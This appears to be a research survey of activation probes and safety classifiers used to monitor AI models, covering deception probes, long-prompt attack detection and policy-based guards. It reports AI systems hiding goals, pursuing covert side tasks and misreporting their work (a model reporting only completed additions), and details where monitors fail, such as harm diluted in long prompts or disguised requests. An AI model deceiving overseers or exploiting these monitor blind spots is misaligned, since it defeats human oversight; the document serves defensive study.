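A grader with a rubric can evaluate only an answer's text. If two models deny having a hidden goal in exactly the same words, but only one denial is true, no criterion about the text can distinguish them. A probe might be able to tell them apart because its input is the model's activations.

A probe also has to work on texts unlike its training examples. Researchers test this by training it on one dataset and applying it to another. Designers have tried to improve transfer with different structural priors. Some designers assume that a concept corresponds to a handful of features from a learned dictionary, some that truth obeys the rules of logic, and some that one definition can cover every kind of deception.

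### One direction for each concept

A linear probe multiplies each number in a list of activations x by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w·x + b

Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, chooses w and b so that σ(score) is close to 1 when the concept is present and close to 0 when it isn't. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. Using a linear probe therefore assumes that a concept such as "this statement is false" shifts the activations in the same direction whatever the text is about. This constraint is why linear probes can fail on exclusive-or problems, but it also leaves few parameters to learn, only 4,097 for a layer with 4,096 activations.

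Even if the right direction exists, training may not find it. If every false statement in the training data is about geography and every true one is about chemistry, a probe can learn to separate the two subjects rather than true statements from false ones, just as a reward model can learn to favour longer responses.

Most of the studies below measure a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

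### Sparse features from a learned dictionary

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation list as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. It has an encoder that computes the features h and a decoder that rebuilds the activations from them:

x ≈ W·h + c

Each column of W is a direction, and the columns form a dictionary. People can often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. A sparse-autoencoder probe is a logistic regression on a few of these features instead of on the raw activations. If a concept corresponds to one or a few features, the probe has fewer irrelevant inputs to learn a shortcut from, so it might transfer better.

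Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. They trained sparse-autoencoder probes on activations from Google's Gemma-2-9B, usually keeping the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two answers. They then checked whether adding these probes to five ordinary methods improved results when the best method for each question was chosen on validation data. With plenty of training data, a sparse-autoencoder probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 questions, and adding the probes slightly lowered average test performance. The probes brought no meaningful gain when training data were scarce or one answer was rare. When some labels were wrong, they did no better than logistic regression on the raw activations.

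To test distribution shift, the team kept eight of the questions and changed the texts. They switched the language in three datasets and, in three others, altered the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The last two came from existing collections of unusually difficult examples. Ordinary logistic regression generalised better overall than the sparse-autoencoder probe.

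Because people can label the features, the team could look for the cause of the failure. One probe had to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences. Of its eight features, one responded to mentions of living rooms and another to materials used in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the features by relevance, and the team kept only the top one. This raised the AUROC on the shifted texts by 0.024, and the same procedure raised it by 0.052 on a test of logical entailment. Spurious features therefore explain part of the failure. The paper contradicts itself on a third task, identifying politicians. It reports that removing features raised the AUROC by 0.077, but concludes that the probe needed all eight.

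In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested how well single features detect a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered from the information supplied. They selected features on SQuAD, a set of passages with questions, and tested them on four other datasets. On SQuAD, a linear probe was right about 90% of the time and the best feature about 80%. Results on the other datasets varied widely. Several features and the linear probe could tell solvable equations from those with an undefined variable. On questions about celebrities, where the unanswerable questions concerned unknown names, a few features did well but the linear probe did badly. The selected features did poorly on yes-or-no questions about passages.

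In an earlier layer, the researchers found features that worked for the equations, the celebrities and the yes-or-no questions, but the search on SQuAD had picked different ones. Combining several features raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not improve on the best single feature on the other datasets. So the dictionary may contain a feature that transfers, but a developer who has only the original data has no reliable way to identify it.

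### New combinations of known concepts

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that linear probes and sparse autoencoders can both fail when familiar concepts appear in a new combination, which they call a compositional shift. The cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has activations.

Suppose a model has only two activations and represents three concepts, each with a strength between 0 and 1. Falsehood has the direction (1, 0), casual chat has (0, 1) and computer code has (−1, −1). With strengths z₁, z₂ and z₃, the activations are

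x = (z₁ − z₃, z₂ − z₃)

A text counts as containing a falsehood when z₁ is above 0.5. The training data include chat with falsehoods and chat about code without falsehoods, but no falsehoods in code. A linear probe that flags a text when the first activation exceeds 0.5 makes no mistakes on these data.

| Text | Strengths | Activations | Probe's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood in chat | z₁ = 0.9, z₂ = 0.6 | (0.9, 0.6) | Falsehood | Falsehood |
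| Chat about code | z₂ = 0.6, z₃ = 0.9 | (−0.9, −0.3) | No falsehood | No falsehood |
| Falsehood in code | z₁ = 0.9, z₃ = 0.6 | (0.3, −0.6) | No falsehood | Falsehood |

The probe misses the falsehood in code because the code direction cancels most of it. No other linear probe could classify all three kinds of text correctly. In chat without code, the first activation equals the strength of the falsehood, so the boundary has to be at 0.5, and that boundary fails on code. Barin-Pacela and colleagues call such a concept linearly represented but not linearly accessible.

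The falsehood is still recoverable, on the assumption that few concepts are present at once. Only falsehood and code can combine to give (0.3, −0.6) without a negative strength. The second activation gives z₃ = 0.6, and the first then gives z₁ = 0.9. This is the proposed remedy, called sparse coding. For each new input, an algorithm searches for the strengths h that minimise

½‖x − W·h‖² + λ · Σ|hⱼ|

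The first term requires the strengths to reproduce the activations, and the second favours explanations that use few concepts. A sparse autoencoder does not run this search. It uses an encoder that is fitted once, and that encoder can depend on which concepts happened to occur together in training. Sparse coding is closer to NOVA, the physics solver that fits its equation anew to each problem.

In simulations with up to 10,000 concepts, sparse coding with the true dictionary was right on about 97% of held-out combinations. In practice, developers have to learn the dictionary from data. Sparse coding with a learned dictionary scored 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but it fell behind the probe with more concepts. Sparse autoencoders were no better than raw activations at any size. Keeping a sparse autoencoder's dictionary but replacing its encoder with sparse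 coding's search hardly improved the results, because many of the dictionary's directions were wrong. Correctly assuming sparsity therefore helps little if the dictionary is poor.

There is much less evidence from real language models. On eight text-classification datasets with activations from Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8%, a linear probe 95.6% and a sparse autoencoder 94.6%. These tests involved no distribution shift, because no public dataset holds out known combinations of concepts. The paper does give a reason to expect linear probes to struggle under such a shift. If a model represents a million concepts and 100 are active at once, linear recovery needs about 20,000 activations and sparse coding about 920, while a typical layer has 4,096. But nobody knows how many concepts a real model represents, so the size of the problem in practice is uncertain.

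### Finding truth by logical consistency

All of these probes need labelled examples, which people can't supply for statements they can't check. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Collin Burns and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that uses logical consistency instead of labels.

It starts from pairs of texts such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Call their activations x⁺ and x⁻. The method first subtracts the average of each group, so that the probe can't simply detect the final word. It then trains a linear probe p(x) = σ(θ·x + b) to minimise the average over all pairs of

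loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, the consistency loss, imposes a soft constraint that the two probabilities add up to one, and is zero when they do. Giving both texts a probability of 0.5 would satisfy it, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises that answer. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total loss of 0 + 0.01 = 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Calling both texts likely, with 0.9 and 0.8, gives 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13.

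According to *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023), the original probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers.

However, truth is not the only thing that reverses between a statement and its negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that arbitrary features satisfy the same conditions. Take any yes-or-no property of the question and write h = 1 if the question has it and h = 0 if it doesn't. The property could be "mentions an animal" or the result of a coin toss. Define a probe by

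p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h

The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero. So this probe has the lowest possible loss, just as a probe for truth would. If h records whether the question mentions an animal, the probe marks both "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats reptiles? Yes" as true.

A linear probe can represent only properties that the activations encode linearly, so not every random labeling is a realistic solution. The same paper found that in practice, methods of this kind pick up whichever feature is most prominent. The law is true but doesn't single out the solution that people want, just as a completely flat field also satisfies the Burgers equation.

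Later papers support this diagnosis. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the difference in wording between the positive and negative templates can satisfy the loss, just as knowledge can. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) notes that consistency under negation should hold for every binary feature, and finds that CCS doesn't reliably reach a good solution on every dataset.

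Enforcing logical consistency more strictly doesn't solve the problem. Glia, the method in *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024), passes the two scores through a final layer that makes the probabilities add up to exactly one, which makes the consistency loss unnecessary. But the animal probe already satisfies this constraint perfectly, so the constraint can't rule it out.

Other unsupervised methods have been more accurate than CCS. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that its method scored 77.0% on mathematics problems, compared with 67.0% for CCS, and 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 63.0% for CCS. The researchers gave CCS an advantage by using its best layer and the better of its two possible ways of assigning "true" and "false". Still, high accuracy on these tests doesn't show what a method would find when another feature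 is more prominent than truth.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) looked at such cases. Most of the probing methods found the most prominent feature rather than the one specified in the prompt. In the paper's data, political leaning and toxicity were the most prominent, so the methods did well when prompted for either of those and badly otherwise. A developer would need labels to notice the difference, but these methods are meant to work without them.

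### One definition of deception

The alternative is to decide what counts as deception and collect labels. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines deception narrowly, as a statement that the model believes to be false. The researchers labelled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of the transcripts contain such a statement. In nearly all cases, the evidence for the label came from the transcript itself. For example, the assistant gives a false answer, a user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies "Yes". The researchers estimate that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong.

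They trained probes on these transcripts and tested them on SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office tasks. An AI agent had a harmless job, such as paying back friends after a holiday, and in half of the runs its instructions also included a hidden side task, such as sending money to someone else. Most of the training data were short conversations, so the long sequences of tool calls in SHADE-Arena were very different from what the probes had been trained on. After every step, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for the answer "No" with its score for "Yes". For the largest agents, most of the probes had an AUROC above 0.90.

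The probes also worked in tests that a text-only monitor could not pass. One model had learned to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. The probe flagged 94% of these denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. Across eight models with hidden goals, the median AUROC was 0.908. A simpler method, which measured how likely each model was to answer "No" when asked whether it had responded truthfully, did about as well, with a median of 0.913.

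Any definition also leaves some cases out. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't try to detect statements that are true but misleading. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a broader scheme with three categories: falsification (an explicit false claim), concealment (leaving out a material fact) and equivocation (evasive wording about a known problem). They put nine language models under pressure in simulated everyday tasks and compared each model's report with the record of what it had done. About a sixth of the 414 deceptive runs they could classify were concealment. In one of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the requested songs to a playlist, abandoned the requested removals, and reported only the additions.

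A direct question can lead a model that is concealing something to state a falsehood, which gives a probe for falsehoods something to detect. For example, a model that skipped part of a task would be lying if it answered "Yes" to "Did you complete every part of the task?" The added questions on SHADE-Arena work this way, but they only draw out falsehoods about what they ask. In a second test environment, BashArena, the question "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" raised the AUROC of one linear probe by 0.12 over the more general question. Writing the question is therefore another way to build in an assumption about what might go wrong.

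A probe can also miss a falsehood because of the context. The model that promoted the cloud provider behaved normally with customers on the free plan. When those customers asked about the hidden goal, the probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in this context the model doesn't represent itself as having the goal, so the probe may be working correctly. But an auditor who tested only the free plan would have missed the hidden goal.

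### High AUROC and low detection

Zhang and colleagues also trained linear probes, one for each kind of deception. They replayed the transcripts through a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used its activations. On runs by Google's Gemini models, the falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but the share of deceptive runs it detected depended heavily on how many false alarms the researchers allowed.

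| False alarms per neutral turn | Falsification probe | All three probes combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a service that rarely sees deception has to use a strict one. Detection then depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores, which hardly affect the AUROC. The table gives false-alarm rates per turn, and the runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate would produce at least one in about 15% of honest 16-turn runs, and a 5% rate, the setting that caught every falsification, would do so in about 56%.

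Adding the other two probes made detection worse. The combined detector had 39 deceptive runs to find, only two more than the falsification probe alone. At the 5% setting it missed ten, so it missed at least eight falsifications that the single probe caught. One likely reason is that three probes have more chances to raise a false alarm, which forces each threshold higher. When some of the probes are weak, combining them to cover more kinds of deception can mean missing cases that a stronger probe would catch alone.

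These percentages are uncertain because 18.9% is 7 of 37 runs, and another language model supplied the labels. The activations also came from a model reading a different model's transcript. They can show that a report contradicts the record, but not what the original model represented when it wrote the report.

### Looser structure or more varied data

Hollinsworth and colleagues changed both the data and the structure of the probe, and their experiments make it possible to separate the two effects to some extent. They compared four designs, each using six layers:

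- a linear probe for each layer, applied to the last token, with the six results averaged
- the same arrangement with a small neural network for each layer instead of a linear probe
- a "covariance" probe, which combines all six layers and measures how the activations vary together across the tokens of the final exchange
- an "axial" probe, a small transformer that learns which layers and tokens to combine, and so makes the fewest assumptions

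The table compares them on two agents. The held-out AUROC is for transcripts like those in training, from the runs the team used to tune the probes. Detection is the share of steps flagged on SHADE-Arena after the agent had begun its side task, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Probe | Nemotron-3 Ultra, held-out AUROC | Nemotron-3 Ultra, detection | Kimi K3, held-out AUROC | Kimi K3, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
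| Linear | 0.97 | 45.6% | 0.92 | 16.4% |
| Small network | 0.98 | 39.2% | 0.92 | 30.5% |
| Covariance | 1.00 | 29.1% | 1.00 | 64.5% |
| Axial | 1.00 | 29.9% | 1.00 | 61.2% |

On familiar transcripts, the two looser designs were almost perfect for both agents. On the distant test, they detected about four times as many steps as the linear probe for Kimi K3, but only about two-thirds as many for Nemotron-3 Ultra. Held-out accuracy did not predict this reversal. With a third agent, Qwen3.5-397B, the covariance probe detected 73.0% of the steps, the axial probe 50.3% and the small network 21.8%.

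The number of parameters doesn't explain the differences. For Qwen3.5-397B, the small networks have about twice as many parameters as the covariance probe. What seems to have helped, on the agents where looser structure did help, was access to more tokens and to combinations of layers. (How probes should combine tokens in very long inputs is a separate design problem for live services.)

Two details make the comparison less certain. All four designs worked best at the highest learning rate the team tried, and the linear probe's loss was still falling steeply there, so better tuning might have improved that probe. The team also set each threshold using the harmless steps from SHADE-Arena itself. A developer would have to choose a threshold in advance, which could lead to worse detection or more false alarms.

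Training on the full set of 153,000 transcripts instead of about 39,000 raised the average AUROC on SHADE-Arena for every combination of the four designs and three agents. The gain was 0.010 or less for 10 of the 12 combinations. The exceptions were both on Kimi K3, where the axial probe gained 0.026 and the small network gained 0.175.

To isolate the effect of source variety, the team changed the number of sources while keeping the number of transcripts fixed. With about 6,000 transcripts, using several sources instead of one raised the AUROC by 0.016 to 0.049 for the linear probe and the small network, and by 0.038 for the axial probe. Neither a strict nor a loose structure made up for having a single source. With 39,000 transcripts, using 28 sources instead of 14 changed the AUROC by at most 0.005.

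This suggests that variety matters mainly up to a point, after which quantity matters more. But no single source had more than about 7,500 usable transcripts, so the team couldn't test a large dataset with little variety. They also built 19 of the 28 sources the same way, by adding a follow-up question to an existing dataset, so the sources may differ less than their number suggests. The experiment used only one agent, Qwen3.5-397B.

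For rare kinds of misbehaviour, developers may have only a handful of real examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers from as few as one positive example. With 1 to 10 positives, using all the available negatives instead of only as many negatives as positives raised the average AUROC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty.

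The benefit did not carry over reliably to new data. On text messages, the extra negatives raised the spam probes' AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered detection at a 1% false-alarm rate by 3.1 percentage points. With 50 to 150 positives, both measures fell. Thousands of ordinary emails contain a lot of information about ordinary email but little about text messages.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional spam from the real examples. Doubling the number of positives with generated spam helped about as much as doubling it with real spam. Multiplying the number by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to learn the style of the generated text. The researchers read the generated emails and found that some were nearly identical.

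## Safety classifiers built for live services

Developers of a live service can't choose what people send it. A Gemini user may paste in an entire code repository, and a probe must then classify about a million tokens as a single input. Kramár and colleagues created a covariate shift by training their cyber-attack probes on about 3,200 prompts, nearly all of them short, and testing them on prompts near Gemini's maximum length. They made the long prompts by combining short requests, some harmful and some harmless, with large amounts of public code.

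### From token scores to one verdict

A probe's rule for combining token scores is a structural prior about how harm is spread through a text. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens and the probe flags any prompt with a final score above zero. A harmful request takes up 100 neighbouring tokens, which score +10 each, and the other 9,900 tokens score −1. The average is

(100 × 10 − 9,900 × 1) / 10,000 = −0.89

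so a probe that averages misses the request. Another rule is to average every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keep the highest result. The best window here scores +10, however much code surrounds it.

This rule is more likely to cause false alarms on long harmless texts. Suppose a harmless window scores above zero once in 100,000 times, and treat the windows as independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in n windows is

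1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

This gives a false-alarm rate of about 1% for 1,000 windows and more than 99.99% for a million. Windows in real text overlap and resemble one another, so the true rate would grow more slowly. But a developer who tests only on short prompts would see a rate of 1% or less and have no warning that it rises on long ones.

An attention probe takes a weighted average in which each token's weight is e^s, where s is a score the probe learns to compute from the activations. This lets it give more weight to suspicious tokens. For the 100 harmful tokens in the example to carry half the total weight, each needs 99 times the weight of an ordinary token, so its s must be 4.6 higher. In a prompt of a million tokens, the gap must be 9.2. Short training prompts never require a gap that large, so the probe may not learn one.

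Researchers at Anthropic proposed a moving average in 2025. The probe updates a running value at each token and keeps the highest value it reaches:

running value = ½ × (this token's score) + ½ × (previous running value)

These rules differ in how much a single stray token affects the score. If one harmless token scores +10 among neighbours at −1, the highest single score is 10, the moving average reaches 4.5, and the unweighted mean over a ten-token window reaches only 0.1. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that uses ten-token windows but weights the tokens within each window by attention, so a stray token can receive more than a tenth of the weight.

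### Results on very long prompts

The table gives miss rates and false-alarm rates in per cent. The harmless conversations discuss cybersecurity over several turns without ever becoming malicious.

| Rule or monitor | Long attacks: misses | Long harmless code: false alarms | Multi-turn attacks: misses | Harmless conversations: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 8.2 |
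| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 |
| Highest moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 75.4 |
| Highest single tokens, 20 sets of weights | 0.0 | 82.1 | 20.9 | 9.8 |
| Attention within windows (selected) | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 11.5 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 19.7 |

Probes that used averaging or attention failed on long attacks, as expected from the arithmetic. The probe that used the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. It adds up the highest score from each of its 20 sets of weights, so each set is another chance for a stray high score. A version with ten sets flagged 7.8% of the harmless prompts. Probes of this kind also varied a lot between training runs, so the number of sets may not explain the whole difference.

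The team chose each probe's threshold on validation data that contained no long prompts, so validation could not reveal the problem. When the team chose the threshold with less weight on misses, the same design's false alarm rate on long harmless code fell from 82% to 23%, and it still missed fewer than 1% of long attacks. But its miss rate on disguised requests rose from 39% to 81%.

The selected probe handled the shift it was designed for but helped much less with some others. It missed 3% of long attacks, compared with 88% for the plain attention probe. On disguised requests, the two probes missed 42% and 43%. The designers knew that long prompts were coming and that a harmful request could take up a small part of one, so they designed the rule for this. They had no comparable knowledge of how people would disguise requests.

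No design was best on every test. A probe trained with attention and run with the highest-token rule missed the fewest multi-turn attacks (2.7%) and disguised requests (3.9%), but it flagged 44% of long harmless prompts and 70% of harmless security conversations.

Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked, giving an overall weighted error of 2.38%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe. However, the activations for such long prompts did not fit in the processors' memory, and moving them in and out made training 22 times more expensive. Structure and data solved the problem about equally well here, but structure was less expensive.

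The special rules brought no benefit when there was no distribution shift. On nine public text-classification tasks, the plain attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.979 for both the highest-token and windowed versions with the same number of weight sets.

Google's AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, also searched through about 2,500 probe designs. Both designs the team kept use a form of the highest-token rule, and the better one had an overall error of 2.53%. However, the search had an advantage because its feedback included errors on some long prompts, although the probes learned their weights from short ones.

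The overall ranking depends on how heavily misses are weighted. The team first weighted a miss at 1, then raised the weight to 5 because the probes were missing too many attacks. With the final weights, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest overall error, 2.04%. With the original weights, its error was 1.32% and the selected probe's was 0.88%. The plain attention probe missed 92% of long attacks but still tied for third place under the original weights, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would not have noticed the problem.

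Probes and language-model monitors make different mistakes, so a service can combine them. Kramár and colleagues used the selected probe for clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

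### Harms that are not on the list

Many services need to screen for more than cyber-attacks. Companies often do this with a classifier trained on a fixed list of harm categories, which can miss harms outside the list. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, retrains its classifier whenever it confirms a new kind of miss. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six rounds of this retraining. The classifier is a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its ten broad categories follow local legal requirements, so they include political content as well as crime and self-harm.

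Customers find some of the gaps. A bank, for example, might notice that the classifier lets through requests for help with gambling. Sangfor's security staff then describe what the new category includes and excludes, and supply at least 30 examples. Language models use these to write about 4,000 labelled training examples. The harmless ones, such as advice against gambling, cover the same subject so that the classifier doesn't learn to flag every mention of it. Software retrains the classifier on all the data collected so far and releases the new version if it does well on the new harm without losing much accuracy on earlier ones.

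The results use a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

A perfect classifier scores 100%. The table shows scores for three categories that the original classifier did not cover: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, misinformation that could cause physical injury, and help with gambling.

| Version | Added in this version | Territorial claims | Physical harm | Gambling |
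|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (original classifier) | 21.6 | 61.0 | 52.4 |
| 1 | A new style of disguised request | 24.6 | 71.3 | 58.1 |
| 2 | Territorial claims | 99.0 | 70.0 | 55.5 |
| 3 | Physical harm | 98.9 | 99.2 | 60.0 |
| 4 | Gambling | 99.4 | 99.6 | 98.6 |

Three rounds of training on other threats raised the gambling score by less than eight points, but adding gambling itself raised it by almost 39. The original classifier caught 43% of harmful gambling requests and flagged 18% of harmless ones, while version 4 caught 99% and flagged 1.5%. Accuracy on six general safety benchmarks changed little over all the updates, even as the list of threats grew.

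Unfamiliar inputs can also cause false positives. The original classifier flagged 67% of the harmless examples in another style of request that was new to it. A missing category can therefore show up as complaints from blocked users as well as undetected harm.

Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard, a competing classifier that updates itself when inputs look statistically unusual. This design relies on new threats looking different from ordinary traffic. Territorial claims and physical-harm misinformation are written in ordinary language, so AdaptiveGuard's detector never flagged them as unusual and the classifier never adapted. It scored 18.8% on territorial claims and 70.1% on physical-harm misinformation.

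Each of Sangfor's updates took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, where the models that write the examples are weak. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges.

The figure of 14 out of 15 measures only how well Sangfor repairs gaps that customers or employees have reported. Sangfor also looks for unreported harms by having staff review groups of at least 30 conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data, but rare harms may never form a group that large.

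### Threat lists drawn from published research

Customers can report a miss only after it has happened. *BraveGuard* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead draws on threats described in published research. Its monitor reads the log of an AI agent that uses a computer, where each step may look harmless even though the whole sequence leaks private data. The researchers organised threats from 110 papers into 28 categories of risk and 32 methods of attack. They turned these into tasks, had an agent attempt them in a controlled environment, and trained the monitor on the labelled logs.

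An existing safety classifier caught only 1% of unsafe logs in one test. Training it on logs from a fixed, hand-written threat list raised this to 61% (F1 62%), and using the list drawn from research raised it to 80% (F1 79%). The full system, which also generates new tasks from the monitor's mistakes, caught 91% (F1 89%).

These F1 scores overstate how well the monitors work. The reported results imply that about 74% of the test logs were unsafe, so a monitor that flagged every log would have an F1 score of about 85%. Only the full system scores higher, and its reported figures imply that it flags about 38% of harmless logs. That rate would be unusable in a live service, where most logs would be harmless.

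The size of each improvement is also uncertain. Given that 74% of the logs are unsafe, the detection rate and accuracy reported for the research-based list imply an F1 of about 82%, but the reported F1 is 79%. The figures for the hand-written list have a similar mismatch. The last step also added training examples, so some of the benefit may come from having more data. Still, detection rose enough between the hand-written list and the updated one to suggest that the fixed list left out important threats.

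Feng and colleagues also tested BraveGuard on logs in a format it had not been trained on. Its F1 was 86%, slightly below the 88% and 89% scored by two versions of a competing system called AgentDoG. On logs from the kind of agent used in BraveGuard's training, BraveGuard scored 89%, while the two AgentDoG versions scored 71% and 72%. Feng and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to format, since AgentDoG's training logs resemble the logs on which it scored higher. They also acknowledge that BraveGuard may cover a threat poorly if no public source describes it.

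### Classifiers that read a policy

Even a fast update takes hours. Some developers instead train a classifier to read a written policy along with each conversation. The policy defines the harm categories, which would otherwise be fixed during training, so an operator can add a category by adding a sentence.

This is useful for harms that matter to only one business. For example, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. A general list of harms would probably not include unauthorised refunds, but an airline could easily write a rule against them.

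In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained such a classifier on simulated conversations with 40,000 different policies. The rules in their test set, DynaBench, did not appear in training. The largest version had an F1 of 73% on DynaBench, compared with 13% to 51% for existing safety classifiers and 70% for GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence about the training data because it kept the starting model and the number of examples the same. WildGuard tests conventional safety categories. The table shows F1 scores in per cent.

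| Training data for Qwen3-4B | WildGuard | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Fixed safety categories | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Varied policies | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Half of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |

Training on fixed categories barely improved the model's ability to apply new rules. Training on varied policies improved both this ability and performance on the usual safety categories, even though the policies did not include those categories. The model still scored 12 points below the specialist on WildGuard. Developers who know exactly which harms matter are therefore better off training on those harms, but they have a good reason to train on policies if they expect the list to change.

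Real policies also contain exceptions. A policy might forbid advice about doses except to verified doctors, for example. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests classifiers on policies at three levels of difficulty. At the first level, every rule stands alone. The second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third expresses the rules in invented concepts that no model could know from training. A classifier gets credit only if it names every rule that a conversation breaks, usually about six, and no others. The table shows the percentage of conversations each classifier got right.

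| Classifier | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The gpt-oss-safeguard models are OpenAI's open-weight classifiers for custom policies. The larger one could often apply separate rules but almost never got everything right when some rules could change the effect of others.

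An exact match requires a model to judge every rule correctly, so it gets harder as policies grow. The policies averaged 16 rules at the first level, 29 at the second and 33 at the third. If GPT-5.5 makes independent mistakes, a 54% success rate on 16 rules means that it judges each rule correctly about 96% of the time. At that accuracy, it would get everything right about 33% of the time with 29 rules and 28% with 33, compared with actual results of 35% and 13%. The longer policy can therefore account for the drop at the second level, but the invented concepts caused difficulty at the third. The same calculation for gpt-oss-safeguard gives 18% at the second level, far above the actual 2%, so exceptions and conditions were a serious problem for it.

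Judging one rule at a time raised that figure from 2% to 42%. But the researchers had already gathered the context relevant to each rule, and gathering it is part of what makes a long policy difficult. The method also requires a separate judgement for every rule, or about 29 per conversation at the second level. A service could reasonably use it on a small share of suspicious conversations, but probably not on all of them.

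A classifier may also take a policy as input without fully applying it. *AdaGuard* (2026) notes that Qwen3Guard, another safety classifier, keeps its own fixed categories when given a policy. An operator with many policies also needs a way to choose among them. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a classifier that first finds the relevant policy in an editable tree and then applies it. It found the right place in the tree in 93% of cases, so about one case in 14 could be judged under the wrong policy.

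DynaBench and SafePyramid define the correct answer by the policy they supply. If the policy omits a harm, a classifier that lets it through is marked correct. These tests measure how well a classifier follows the operator's policy, but not whether it would detect a harm the operator left out. Editing a written policy fixes such a gap faster than retraining, but someone has to find the gap first, as with an incomplete rubric.

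### Monitors that rely on written reasoning

Some monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built one by giving a language model a list of six reasoning errors: misreading the task, drawing an invalid inference, miscalculating, reasoning in circles, drifting off the question, and reaching a conclusion without supporting steps. The monitor reads each step as it appears and stops the model it is monitoring when it finds an error.

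They tested it on 600 pieces of faulty reasoning, some with natural mistakes and some produced by attacks. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each of four models found the first faulty step. The prompt without the list also did not ask the monitor to classify the error.

| Model used as monitor | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92.0 | 59.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.0 | 54.8 |
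| GPT-5.5 | 89.7 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 90.3 | 88.8 |

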